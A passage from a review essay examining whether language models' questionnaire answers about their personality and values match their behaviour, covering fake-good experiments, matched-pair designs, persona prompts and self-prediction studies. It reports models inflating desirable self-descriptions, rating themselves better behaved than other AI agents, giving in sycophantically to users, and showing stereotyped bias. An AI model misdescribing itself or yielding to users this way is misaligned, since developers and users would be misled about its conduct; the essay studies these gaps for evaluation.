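This supports Tett and Simonet's complaint that such a questionnaire measures ability under the wrong name. Forced choice had less of this problem, but its validity also fell, to between .05 and .07, when the researchers removed the general tendency. An employer who wants to know about a particular trait shouldn't trust ratings faked to this extent.

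Cao found that when people faked their interests, the match between their reported interests and their job predicted less, and that forced choice didn't reduce this loss either.

### Forced choice with language models

In *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave six models 120 Big Five statements, first one at a time and then in groups of three. Each group covered three traits, and its statements differed by no more than two points on a ten-point desirability scale. The models ranked the statements by how well they described "your nature as an AI". The researchers presented each group in all six possible orders to reduce the influence of position, and regrouped the statements to make five different tests.

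In both formats, the models scored high on conscientiousness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism. Forced choice separated the traits more clearly. Most models scored well above their agreeableness on conscientiousness, while the two were nearly equal on ratings. Extraversion was also much lower than on ratings. Changing the randomness of the models' output affected forced-choice scores less than ratings.

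Part of the clearer separation may come from the scoring. Li and colleagues added a point for the statement ranked first and subtracted one for the statement ranked last, with the signs swapped for reverse-keyed statements, rather than using a Thurstonian model. If an AI model ranks the conscientious statement first in most groups, a statement for another trait has to come last, and extraversion may have lost points this way.

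They also report that forced choice was more consistent, with values of .78 to .93 compared with .33 to .85 for ratings, but these figures measure different things. For ratings, consistency means that ordinary and reversed statements give the same trait score, while for forced choice it means that a model ranks the same statements the same way when their order changes. A model that ranked them at random would still score about .66 on the forced-choice measure, because the formula counts whichever ranking is more common. DeepSeek-V3's .93 is well above that, but the .78 for GLM-4-9B, a small model, is much closer to it.

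A forced choice can also make a model appear to have a preference. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for cultural values, reviews earlier experiments with conflicting results on whether fixed options strengthen or weaken the views models express. In one, models' survey answers became almost random once the researchers corrected for the order and labels of the options. In another, five of six written answers from GPT-4 favoured neither side.

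### Models told to fake good

Li and colleagues never gave the models a reason to fake. Okada and colleagues did, and they matched their statements much more closely for desirability. They checked the desirability ratings from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by having both models rate 100 adjectives that people had already rated. Each model's ratings correlated with the human ones at .95.

An optimisation program then chose 30 pairs from 98 statements. Each pair covers two different traits, and each trait appears in 12 pairs. The desirability ratings within a pair differ by .03 on average and by .18 at most. For example, one pair is "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure", and another is "Get back at others" and "Shirk my duties".

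The researchers wrote 50 synthetic personas, each with randomly drawn levels of the Big Five. Every persona prompt described all five traits in ordinary adjectives, with words such as "very" or "a bit" for their strength. Nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, played each persona four times:

| | Be as honest as possible | Give a really good impression |
|---|---|---|
| 60 statements rated singly, from 1 to 7 | 50 questionnaires per model | 50 questionnaires per model |
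| The same 60 statements in 30 pairs | 50 questionnaires per model | 50 questionnaires per model |

For the pairs, the models also answered on a seven-point scale, from "left much more accurate" to "right much more accurate", with "about the same" in the middle, so they could decline to choose. The researchers used item response theory to turn the answers in both formats into trait scores, with a Thurstonian model for the pairs. The effect size for each model and trait was *d<sub>z</sub>*, the average change from honest to fake-good scores divided by the standard deviation of those changes. The researchers reversed its sign for neuroticism, so a positive number always means the scores became more desirable.

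With ratings, all 45 combinations of model and trait shifted significantly in the desirable direction, but only four did with matched pairs. Every model shifted less with pairs, and the reduction was generally largest for the models that had shifted most with ratings.

The count of four may make the pairs look more resistant than they were. With 50 personas and a correction for making 90 comparisons, a shift has to reach roughly 0.5 to count as significant. Okada and colleagues treat shifts above 0.2 as a reason for caution, and they report that some models still shifted noticeably. Using human figures from Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues (2023), they describe the shifts on ratings as similar in size to those of people told to fake. But the human studies used many different questionnaires and did not always match their statements.

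A questionnaire could also resist faking by giving everyone nearly the same score. To rule this out, the researchers correlated the honest scores with the trait levels they had assigned to the personas. Ratings usually recovered these levels better than the pairs did, but most correlations for the pairs were at least .50, which the researchers consider acceptable. The comparison slightly favors the ratings, since they produce 60 answers and the pairs produce 30.

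### What matched pairs can't detect

How Okada and colleagues matched the statements probably explains part of both results. They required at least 40% of the pairs to combine an ordinary statement with a reversed one, which should help Thurstonian scoring find a respondent's overall level. Twelve pairs do, but all of them involve neuroticism. If we score that trait as emotional stability instead, the two statements in every pair point towards the same end of their traits, either desirable or undesirable. None of the 30 pairs matches a desirable statement like "Get chores done right away" with an undesirable one like "Avoid contacts with others".

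Suppose a model becomes one standard deviation more conscientious, agreeable, outgoing, open and calm at once. The appeal of both statements in each pair then changes in the same direction, and if the statements reflect their traits equally strongly, the difference in appeal stays the same. Only pairs whose statements differ in strength would reveal the change, and only weakly, as with Rosa and Sam. An instruction to fake good produces this kind of shift across all the traits, so the pairs were bound to leave much of it undetected.

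This also helps explain why the pairs recovered the assigned traits less well. The personas' desirable traits had an average correlation of about .31, so some personas were generally better than others. Even a perfect measure of each persona's relative strengths would correlate only about .74 with its assigned levels.

Matched pairs resist an all-round shift in scores, which is useful when the shift is fake. But a safe persona prompt might actually make a model behave more carefully, considerately and calmly, and matched pairs would hide most of that change too. If ratings mostly reflect how closely a model resembles a good assistant, as the work by Zierahn and colleagues suggests, matched pairs also discard much of the difference between models' ratings. A developer can still use them to see whether a prompt changes the balance between traits, such as caution and sociability.

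### Safe personas and assigned roles

The instruction in this experiment was to make a good impression in general, which is the easiest case for matched pairs. A safe persona prompt is closer to the warehouse job, because it names the traits the developer wants. "Do things according to a plan" and "Have a vivid imagination" both have a desirability rating of 7.93, but a prompt to be cautious and reliable clearly favors the first, whether or not the model will plan its work.

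A developer could write pairs in which both statements suit the persona, such as "I admit my mistakes" and "I ask before taking a risky step". The prompt would then favour neither statement by much. But the answers would show only which safe trait the model claims more strongly, and the developer wants to know whether it has either.

The study's "true" profiles were also assigned roles. If a model is told "You are very organised" and then answers that it makes plans and sticks to them, it has shown that it can turn a description into questionnaire answers. Okada and colleagues had good reason to use such profiles, because nobody has independent knowledge of a model's real trait levels. Their results show that matched pairs limit how far models can distort an assigned profile on request. The researchers did not give the models a task in which the persona could have behaved well or badly.

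Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared a kind of forced choice with behaviour. They measured how often models misbehaved or made mistakes in different situations, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user disagreed. They then described the situations to the models and asked for predictions. The average correlation with behaviour was only .04 when the models estimated their own rates directly, but .22 when they chose between two situations.

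The direct question failed partly because models often denied that they would misbehave in any situation, which gives no information about where the risk is greater. Models that must choose between situations can't deny them all, much as matched statements stop an applicant from claiming every virtue. But models also predicted their own behaviour better, at .16, when the question was about capable AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar therefore suspect that forced choice draws on knowledge of how AI assistants usually behave. The advantage of forced choice also disappeared when the models saw the exact test questions. Choosing between situations still gave .22, while estimating their own rates gave .24.

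## Whether models behave as they describe themselves

Even a questionnaire that nobody can fake is of little use for safety if a model's answers don't match its behaviour. Researchers have compared answers with behaviour in dozens of models without assigning them a persona. Answers about broad traits such as agreeableness predict behaviour poorly. Answers about a specific act predict it better, but much of their accuracy depends on asking the question and observing the act in the same conversation.

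### Personality scores and behavioural tasks

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave a Big Five questionnaire and a questionnaire about self-regulation to 12 instruction-tuned models, meaning models that developers have trained to follow instructions. They ranged from small open models to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The same models then did tasks adapted from psychology experiments:

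- **Risk:** The model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earn points and bad cards lose them.
- **Bias:** The model pairs terms for two social groups, such as typically White and Black names, with words like "good" and "bad".
- **Honesty:** The model answers factual questions, half of them containing invented names, and rates its confidence. The researchers compare this rating with its accuracy, and with a second rating that it gives on reviewing the answer.
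- **Sycophancy:** The model answers a moral dilemma that has no correct answer, then sees it again with a user's opposing opinion. The researchers record whether it changes its answer.

Earlier research on people provided predictions for most pairs of trait and task. For example, extraverted people tend to take more risks, and agreeable people tend to conform more. In the models, only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

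This is a strange test, though, because a model could describe its usual behaviour accurately and still fail. Each model answered under three ordinary system prompts and three levels of randomness, with three repeats of each combination. The researchers then checked whether, within each model, the runs with higher trait scores also showed more of the expected behaviour. But 27 runs of one model may differ by little more than chance.

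A model's self-description also doesn't always imply the behavior that goes with the same traits in humans. A model can describe itself as kind and cooperative without implying that it will give in to a user's opinion, and its developer would probably not want it to.

### Broad traits and single acts

Personality traits predict single acts weakly in people too. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, a follow-up by much the same team, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) cite human research in which such correlations rarely exceed .20. They argue that the earlier study may have used the wrong kind of questionnaire.

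This objection explains part of the result. If a trait and a task truly correlated at .20 in the human direction, about 17% of tests with 27 pairs of measurements would reach statistical significance, which isn't far from the observed 24%. But nearly all of those significant results would point in the human direction, so weak links can't explain why only 52% of the actual significant results did.

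Traits are better at predicting what someone does on average. If a trait correlates at *r* with each of *k* acts, and the acts correlate at *ρ* with one another, its correlation with their average is

$$r_k = \frac{r\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1 + (k-1)\rho}}$$

With *r* = .20 and *ρ* = .10, the correlation between self-report and behaviour rises from .20 for one act to .53 for the average of 20. Researchers can therefore test self-report more fairly by comparing it with behaviour averaged over many responses or by asking about the specific act they intend to observe.

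### A questionnaire written for language models

Contreras took the first approach with his questionnaire for language models, but scores on it correlated only .09 with people's ratings. Its statements cover 12 kinds of behaviour that AI researchers had seen vary between models. He used statistics to group the statements that models answered similarly, which produced the five scales. Responsiveness covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request, while deference covers keeping to the request and withholding judgement. Guardedness covers caution and refusing ambiguous requests, and boldness covers originality and strong opinions. Verbosity covers adding disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help.

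To sample behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 everyday requests and had each of the 25 models answer every request five times. Three AI judges rated the 2,500 responses on the same five qualities, with no judge rating models from its own developer, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table shows how closely the three sources agreed about which models had more of each quality.

| Quality | Self-report and people | Self-report and AI judges | People and AI judges |
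|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 |

People and AI judges agreed moderately well about how the models behaved, so there were real differences between the models. The models' own answers mostly did not reflect them. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

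Unreliable ratings can't explain this gap. Even perfectly reliable self-reports could correlate with human ratings no higher than the square root of the ratings' reliability. For guardedness, which people rated most consistently, that limit is √.62 = .79, and the observed correlation was −.14. For verbosity, the limit is √.31 = .56, and the observed correlation of .40 is about 71% of it.

Even for verbosity, models' self-reports match their behavior only partly. Models that called themselves wordy did not write noticeably longer responses, and self-report and word count correlated at just .12. Contreras suggests that the self-reports match people's impression of unrequested extras better than they match length.

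With 25 models, the correlations for single scales are uncertain. The true correlation for guardedness could plausibly be anywhere from −.49 to .16. The average across the five qualities is more certain, with an upper limit of .18, so this questionnaire is at best weakly related to behaviour. Because the statements concern things models actually do, Contreras can rule out the explanation that human personality terms don't suit models.

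He also found that the models had no single self-description to compare with behaviour. They rated statements about 12 kinds of behaviour, then chose between four options in short scenarios about the same 12. The two methods ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −.07.

The result for responsiveness is a reason for caution in using AI judges to check self-reports. The models' claims to be responsive look fairly accurate when compared with AI judges' ratings (.53), but human ratings of the same models give them little support (.18). One possible reason is that the judges and the models have similar ideas of what a good assistant is like. Contreras treats the difference as suggestive because it comes from one statistical test with a borderline result (*p* = .04).

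### Asking about the specific act

Kocielnik and colleagues took the second approach, using the Theory of Planned Behaviour. In this theory, people form an intention based on their attitude to an act, what they think others expect and how confident they are that they can do it, and this intention predicts the act. Questionnaires based on the theory specify the act and the setting, as in "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully." In people, intentions correlate with behaviour at about .47, more than twice the usual limit for broad traits.

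The researchers gave 11 models such questions, along with tasks on risk, sycophancy, honesty and bias. The questionnaire for each task had two versions, which described different ways of acting, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains in the card game. At first, each model answered the questionnaire and did the task in one conversation, with no instruction to be consistent.

Answers and behaviour correlated at .40 on average across the card game, sycophancy and honesty. Under identical conditions, the best Big Five trait for each task correlated with behaviour at only .06 or .07. Of 88 correlations between a Big Five trait and a task, three were statistically significant, and two of those were in the opposite direction to the one expected. So the breadth of the questions matters, and the poor results with personality questionnaires are partly due to the questionnaires themselves.

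The researchers then put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, keeping the system prompt and other settings the same. The last column of this table shows how similarly the models behaved in the two arrangements.

| Task | Answers and behaviour, same conversation | Answers and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in one arrangement and the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .45 |
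| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Card game | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

When models described themselves and did the tasks in separate conversations, the link between self-description and behavior disappeared for sycophancy but mostly survived for honesty. With all tasks combined, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B still had clearly positive correlations. Qwen 235B's correlation fell from .72 to −.14.

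The correlations on the bias task are negative. When models expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias, they made *more* stereotyped associations. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as a success for the theory, since people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same reversal. The relationship is stable, but a developer who took the models' answers at face value would wrongly expect a stronger stated intention to mean fewer stereotyped associations.

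### Consistency with text already on the page

A language model continues the text in its context. If it has just written that it will stand by its opinions when a user disagrees, standing by them is a natural continuation, so the earlier answer helps cause the behaviour it seems to predict. When the task comes in a new conversation, the earlier answer has no effect because it isn't in the context.

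The questions can have a similar influence. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models tended to adopt a policy after merely evaluating it. For example, a model might turn over 15 cards when it hasn't been asked anything, 10 after agreeing to be careful in a questionnaire about careful play, and 20 after agreeing to be bold in one about bold play. Its answers across the two questionnaires would predict its behaviour perfectly, even though it has no leaning of its own towards caution or boldness.

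The sycophancy results fit this explanation well. The models gave fairly similar questionnaire answers in both arrangements (a correlation of .59), but they behaved differently once the questionnaire was no longer in the conversation. For Qwen 235B, the settings that led it to give in most in one arrangement led it to give in least in the other (a correlation of −.96).

This also means the models compare less favorably with people. In studies of people, time often passes between stating an intention and acting on it, and participants don't have their completed questionnaire in front of them. The separate conversations are closer to those conditions, and in them the models matched the human figure of .47 only on honesty.

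The honesty result is the best evidence here for a disposition that models can report. Training, or something else that lasts beyond a single conversation, may shape both how a model describes its confidence and how it uses that confidence. Kocielnik and colleagues treat this as provisional because the two honesty questionnaires don't describe opposite policies, so they can't be used to check cleanly how the questions influence the answers.

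It makes sense for developers to ask a model about itself in one conversation and test its behavior in another, since real users won't begin by giving it a questionnaire. Both teams also tried persona prompts, which mostly changed what the models said about themselves.

### Answers to real users

Card games and staged disagreements are very different from what most people use chatbots for. Song, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, used 104 real requests from chatbot conversations, advice columns and online forums. Each came with five possible responses. In an earlier study, 681 people had rated how well these responses matched their own thinking and had filled in questionnaires about their values and personality. A response counted as benevolent if people who scored high on benevolence tended to identify with it.

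The researchers then calculated the probability that each of eight open models assigned to each response. A model that assigns higher probabilities to benevolent responses than to ambitious ones gets a higher benevolence score. The researchers used these scores to rank ten values and the Big Five traits for each model, and compared the rankings with those from questionnaires.

Two questionnaires about the same values produced similar rankings, with an average correlation of .74, but their correlations with the response probabilities were only .28 to .31. For the Big Five traits, the questionnaires correlated at .77 with each other but only .11 to .26 with the probabilities. These trait correlations are rough, because a ranking of five things can produce a high or low correlation by chance. For individual models, they ranged from −.80 to .90.

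One explanation is that questionnaire items make their purpose obvious. When the researchers asked models whether an item measured a particular trait or value, the models did well on standard questionnaires and very poorly on the realistic responses. The researchers also rewrote questionnaire items to hide their purpose, changing "Is talkative", for example, to "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". On the Big Five questionnaire, the trait an item measured explained 49% of the variation in a model's answers before the rewriting and 24% after. Much of the consistency in the models' personality profiles seems to come from the models recognising the trait and answering to match.

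Instruction tuning had a similarly uneven effect. It raised questionnaire scores for socially approved values in 11 of 12 comparisons between a base model and its tuned version, while the corresponding scores from response probabilities rose in seven and fell in five. Demographic personas, such as "elderly" or "left-wing", shifted questionnaire answers roughly in line with differences between human groups, without a matching change in the probabilities.

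Song and colleagues measured something between questionnaire answers and free behaviour. The models rated responses the researchers supplied, and might have written quite different ones themselves. People's questionnaire answers predicted which responses they identified with, but this is an easier test than it looks because saying "this is how I think" is another self-report.

Taubenfeld and colleagues found a similar mismatch without using probabilities. They had models advise users on realistic dilemmas and checked whether each model's advice was more in line with the questionnaire statements it agreed with more strongly. The relationship was inconsistent, and for several traits, stronger agreement was associated with less of the corresponding behaviour.

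### Tests of sexism, racism and morality

The gap matters more when the questionnaire concerns a harm developers are trying to prevent. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, 2025) tested 17 models on established questionnaires about sexism, racism and moral values, and paired each questionnaire with an ordinary task. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white people moving to American cities, and advised users on moral dilemmas.

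The questionnaires looked reasonable when compared with one another. Models with higher sexism scores also tended to have higher racism scores, as psychologists would expect from people, with a correlation of .47. But no questionnaire had more than a weak correlation with behaviour in the expected direction, and for sexism and racism the correlations were negative. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism but used many words about warmth and generosity in women's reference letters, a stereotyped pattern that can count against women in hiring.

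Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women or Black people trigger the caution models learn in training, while a request for a reference letter doesn't. A model would then be like a job applicant who recognises that the question about theft is a test but doesn't realise that the manager is also watching how he treats the receptionist.

Larger models within a family tended to do better on the racism questionnaire but worse on the housing task, which measures whether white users get recommendations for more prosperous neighbourhoods. The larger models may not be more prejudiced, since a small model may know too little about Chicago to discriminate even if it has absorbed the same stereotypes. The discrimination would harm users either way. The researchers used only one task for each questionnaire, so another test of racial bias could rank the models differently.

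### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish the preferences people state from those they reveal through their choices. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) applied this distinction to 24 models and 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity. They measured stated preferences by asking the models which of two values mattered more. To measure revealed preferences, they gave the models 3,000 dilemmas in which values conflicted and ranked the values by how often each model's choices favoured them.

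The agreement between models' stated and revealed rankings depended heavily on whether the models could decline to choose. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a value every time, its two rankings correlated at about .2. When it could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, and the researchers excluded those answers, the correlation rose to about .7. Many of the forced choices in its stated ranking apparently reflected only very weak preferences.

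But when models could also decline in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Some gave a neutral answer almost every time, leaving too few choices for a meaningful ranking. A high correlation therefore shows that a model's firm stated priorities can predict its choices when it has to choose, but not how it would act if it could ask a question or suggest a compromise, as it often can in real use.

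The researchers also put each model's own stated ranking into its system prompt before the dilemmas. This didn't reliably make its choices match that ranking, and Claude models' choices matched their rankings less well than before.

People's choices don't match their stated values very closely either. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) turned 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice into multiple-choice questions in which each option expressed a different value. Ten models and 47 people answered the questions and also completed a values questionnaire. Questionnaire answers and choices correlated at .32 for the models and .41 for the people. Each correlation covers only ten values, so the difference between them means little.

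Any two of the ten models made almost identical choices on average, with correlations of .99 or higher, while correlations between pairs of people ranged from −.79 to .98. If models hardly differ in what they choose, even a perfect questionnaire would be little help in deciding which model to trust.

### Knowledge of the model or of AI assistants

When a model predicts its own behaviour, it may be drawing on general knowledge of how AI assistants behave. Blandfort and Pawar found more evidence of this when they showed models the exact test items. Answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted a model's behaviour at .28, compared with .24 for answers about the model itself. The average of the *other* models' answers about themselves predicted it at .35.

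Models described themselves as better behaved than AI agents in general. In the six tests where a high rate meant harmful behaviour, the rates they gave for themselves were 9 percentage points lower when they were shown the exact items and 15 points lower when they were shown only a description of the situation. Questions about AI agents in general predicted the models' behaviour at least as well and drew less flattering answers, which gives developers a simple alternative to asking a model about itself.

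These averages hide large differences in how much there was to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the share of a model's behaviour that is specific to it as

$$1 - \left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2$$

where *r* is the correlation between its rates and the average rates of the other models, and *c* is the highest correlation that the noise in the measurements would allow. If *r* is .72 and *c* is .90, the share is 1 − .8² = 36%. On a test of academic knowledge it was only about 4%, since most models find the same subjects hard. On tests of whether an agent follows a company's policies, it reached about 97%. Those tests gave self-knowledge the most room to show itself, and self-reports did badly there too, although predicting a long interaction from its opening is difficult for anyone.

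### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement between these studies comes from calculating correlations over different things.

| Study | What varies | Correlation between self-report and behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Contreras | Models | .09 |
| Kocielnik and colleagues, same conversation | Runs of one model | .40 without the bias task |
| Kocielnik and colleagues, separate conversations | Runs of one model | −.07 for sycophancy, .53 for honesty |
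| Song and colleagues | Ten values within a model | .28 to .31 |
| Huang and colleagues | Ten values | .32 |
| Mahajan and colleagues | 16 values within a model | Below zero to about .7, depending on the options |
| Blandfort and Pawar | Situations within a model | .04 from a description, .24 with the exact items |

Even if a model correctly reports that it values honesty over ambition, we can't tell from this whether it is more honest than another model. The ranking of values within a model is also the easiest to get right from general knowledge, because nearly all assistants put benevolence above power. A correlation of .3 within models is therefore less impressive than the same correlation between models would be.

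Researchers still disagree about whether models behave as they describe themselves. Blandfort and Pawar list several studies in which stated preferences predicted behaviour in particular settings, including *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* by Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute. They object that these studies did not compare such predictions with ones made without consulting the model. A correct prediction may still be useful to a developer, but without that comparison it isn't evidence of self-knowledge.

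### Larger and newer models

Larger models may describe themselves more accurately, but the evidence is inconsistent across studies. In Han and colleagues' experiments, the smaller Llama and Qwen models matched the human direction 43–50% of the time, compared with 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen 235B. Only Qwen 235B's result was clearly better than chance. However, its answers stopped predicting its behaviour when Kocielnik and colleagues separated the conversations, so its success may not extend to other questions.

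Song and colleagues tested a larger and a smaller model from each of four families. The larger model's questionnaire answers about values matched its response probabilities better in all four families, with agreement on the longer questionnaire averaging .44, compared with .18 for the smaller models. On personality traits, the larger model did better in only two families. Mahajan and colleagues found that more capable models had stated preferences closer to their revealed ones (.58), but only when the models could decline the abstract questions and not the dilemmas. Capability made no clear difference under the other two arrangements.

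Blandfort and Pawar tested the newest models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. On the four tests that allowed a fair comparison, these models' self-reports correlated with their behaviour only .02 more than those of smaller models, though the uncertainty allows for a real improvement of up to .17. Reasoning helped two of the three predict their own behaviour from the exact test items, but it helped about as much when they were asked about AI agents in general. The models had become better at predicting what an AI assistant would do, but there was no sign that self-prediction in particular had improved.

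## Experiments that assign a persona and then measure behaviour

A persona might make a model act more safely even if the model describes itself inaccurately. In experiments, prompts that assign a broad trait, such as agreeableness, often change the model's self-ratings a lot but its behaviour much less. Prompts with explicit or nearly explicit instructions have changed behaviour substantially in some experiments, but they are less reliable when something else in the situation encourages the opposite behaviour.

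### Personas that mostly changed self-ratings

Han and colleagues gave trait personas to the same 12 models whose questionnaire answers had failed to predict their behaviour. They tested two links between traits and behaviour that research on people suggests. An agreeable persona should make a model give in more often to a user's opinion. People with good self-control tend to take fewer risks, so a self-regulated persona should make a model turn over fewer cards. They built each persona from words describing the trait and tried three ways of phrasing the prompt.

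They then asked how well each score revealed whether a model had the persona, using logistic regression:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta z + \text{controls}$$

Here *p* is the probability that the persona was present and *z* is the score in standard deviations. Each extra standard deviation multiplies the odds that the persona was present by *e<sup>β</sup>*.

| Persona | Score | β across the three phrasings |
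|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | Self-rated agreeableness | 3.6 to 4.4 |
| Agreeable | Sycophancy | −0.05 to 0.32 |
| Self-regulated | Self-rated self-regulation | 2.2 to 2.9 |
| Self-regulated | Risk-taking | −0.14 to 0.20 |

With one phrasing, β was 3.95 for self-rated agreeableness, so an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds by about 52. For sycophancy, β was 0.03, which multiplies the odds by only 1.03. The highest β for sycophancy, 0.32, was statistically significant, so one phrasing may have had a small effect. None of the risk-taking results were significant.

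These numbers are not effect sizes like *d*, because β grows quickly once two groups hardly overlap. If the groups are equally large and their scores follow normal curves with the same spread, the two are related by

$$\beta = d\sqrt{1 + d^2/4}$$

A β of 3.95 then corresponds to a *d* of about 2.5, and a β of 0.32 to a *d* of about 0.3. This is only a rough guide, because the self-report regression included six traits and the behavioural one included a single score.

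The links between these traits and tasks may be weak. A self-controlled card player, for instance, might turn over whatever number of cards earns the most points. But even with a correlation of .20, about the most to expect in people, a persona that raises a trait by 2.5 standard deviations should move behaviour by 2.5 × .20 = 0.5 standard deviations if the trait causes the behaviour, and the experiment found a smaller shift. If the true correlation is only .10, the expected shift is 0.25 standard deviations, which is within the range of the results for sycophancy.

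Han and colleagues tested only two tasks and combined the results from all 12 models. An average near zero could occur because some models became more sycophantic and others less. The experiment is good evidence that self-description can change a lot while behaviour changes little, but it can't show that this usually happens.

Kocielnik and colleagues gave 11 models 30 character descriptions that differed in things like occupation and personality. They checked whether, for example, the characters that described themselves as more sycophantic on a questionnaire also behaved more sycophantically in a task. The questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations.

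The personas made self-reports more consistent between conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task, but they did not make behaviour match the self-reports. The correlation between self-report and behaviour rose only from −.07 to .09 for sycophancy, fell from .53 to .38 for honesty, and changed little for the card game and the bias task. Personas did not restore the correlation in any model where it had disappeared when the conversations were separated, and it was weaker in the two models where it had remained.

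The personas may still have changed behaviour. A character could make a model much more sycophantic without a matching change in its self-description, and the correlation would stay low. Many of the characters also had no obvious attitude to a card game. The experiment does show that a steady self-description is poor evidence that a persona is controlling what a model does.

### A worked comparison

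In an invented example, a developer tells a coding agent that it is a cautious assistant, then compares the change in how cautious it says it is with the change in how often it does something risky, such as deleting files without a backup. Self-ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the agent does 400 runs in each condition.

| | Without the persona | With the persona | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
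| Self-rated caution, from 1 to 5 | 3.8 | 4.7 | +0.9 |
| Runs with a risky act | 88 of 400 (22%) | 76 of 400 (19%) | −3 points |

For self-rated caution, the effect size is

$$d = \frac{4.7 - 3.8}{0.5} = 1.8$$

A risky act either happens or doesn't, so the standard deviation comes from its average rate, 20.5%:

$$d = \frac{0.22 - 0.19}{\sqrt{0.205 \times 0.795}} = \frac{0.03}{0.404} = 0.07$$

The change in self-rating is about 24 times as large as the change in behaviour. But the second estimate is uncertain. The standard error of the difference between the two percentages is

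$$\sqrt{\frac{0.22 \times 0.78}{400} + \frac{0.19 \times 0.81}{400}} = 0.0285$$

The 95% confidence interval is therefore 3 ± 1.96 × 2.85 percentage points, which runs from a fall of 8.6 points to a rise of 2.6. Because the interval includes zero, the developer can't be confident that the persona reduced risky acts.

She also cannot conclude that the persona had no effect. A fall of 8.6 points would prevent 39% of the risky acts, which would easily justify adding a sentence to the prompt. She can say that behaviour changed far less than self-description, because even a fall of 8.6 points is a *d* of only 0.21. She would need about 2,800 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 22% to 19%.

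The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. If the agent did the same 20 tasks 20 times each, the 400 runs would be weaker evidence of how it behaves on other tasks, and the interval would usually need to be wider.

### Decisions that don't mention the trait

One way to answer the objection about weak links is to choose tasks that reflect a trait in people. For *ActTraitBench*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) wrote short scenarios and tried them on Chinese-speaking volunteers who also filled in a Big Five questionnaire. They replaced scenarios that didn't match the questionnaire and ended up with 11 that did, with correlations from .21 to .54. Some of those correlations may be too high, because the researchers kept the scenarios that happened to work in samples of 47 or 94 people.

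In one scenario, the respondent is buying a plain metal cup for 99 points and can pay extra for an artistic version that works no better. The extra amount, from 0 to 99, is meant to reflect an appreciation of art, which is part of openness. The respondent then explains the choice, and GPT-5.4 scores the amount and the explanation together from 1 to 5.

The researchers told 14 models to play characters who were high or low on each trait, with target scores of 4 and 2. They measured how far the models' questionnaire answers and decisions were from those targets. Smaller numbers mean a closer match:

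| Model | Questionnaire answers | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Average of all 14 models | 0.44 | 0.59 |

Yang and colleagues describe a severe mismatch between self-description and decisions in every model. Their numbers support this for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro but not for GPT-4o or DeepSeek V3, whose decisions missed the targets by about as much as their answers did.

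The personas also changed decisions more than this description suggests. A model unaffected by the persona would get the same decision score for a high character as for a low one, so its distances from 4 and 2 would add up to at least 2, an average of at least 1. The actual average was 0.59, so decisions for the high and low characters must have differed by at least 2 − 2 × 0.59 = 0.82 points on average. The same calculation gives at least 1.1 points for the questionnaire answers. The personas therefore changed both, but the questionnaire answers matched the assigned levels more closely.

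Some of the measured change in decisions may come from how the models explained them. A model playing an art lover can offer 30 points and write warmly about beauty, and the judge's score reflects both the offer and the explanation. Scoring only the number of points offered would be a stricter test of behaviour.

Yang and colleagues also tried making the models reflect before deciding. Each model had to state its traits, say which of them the situation involved, and plan how to act consistently. The average squared difference between self-reports and decisions fell from 1.13 to 0.89. It fell by 37% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but rose by 25% for the small Qwen3 8B. The improvement would make sense if models tend to act consistently with text already in the conversation, since this method puts a self-description there just before the decision.

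### Personas that changed choices in games

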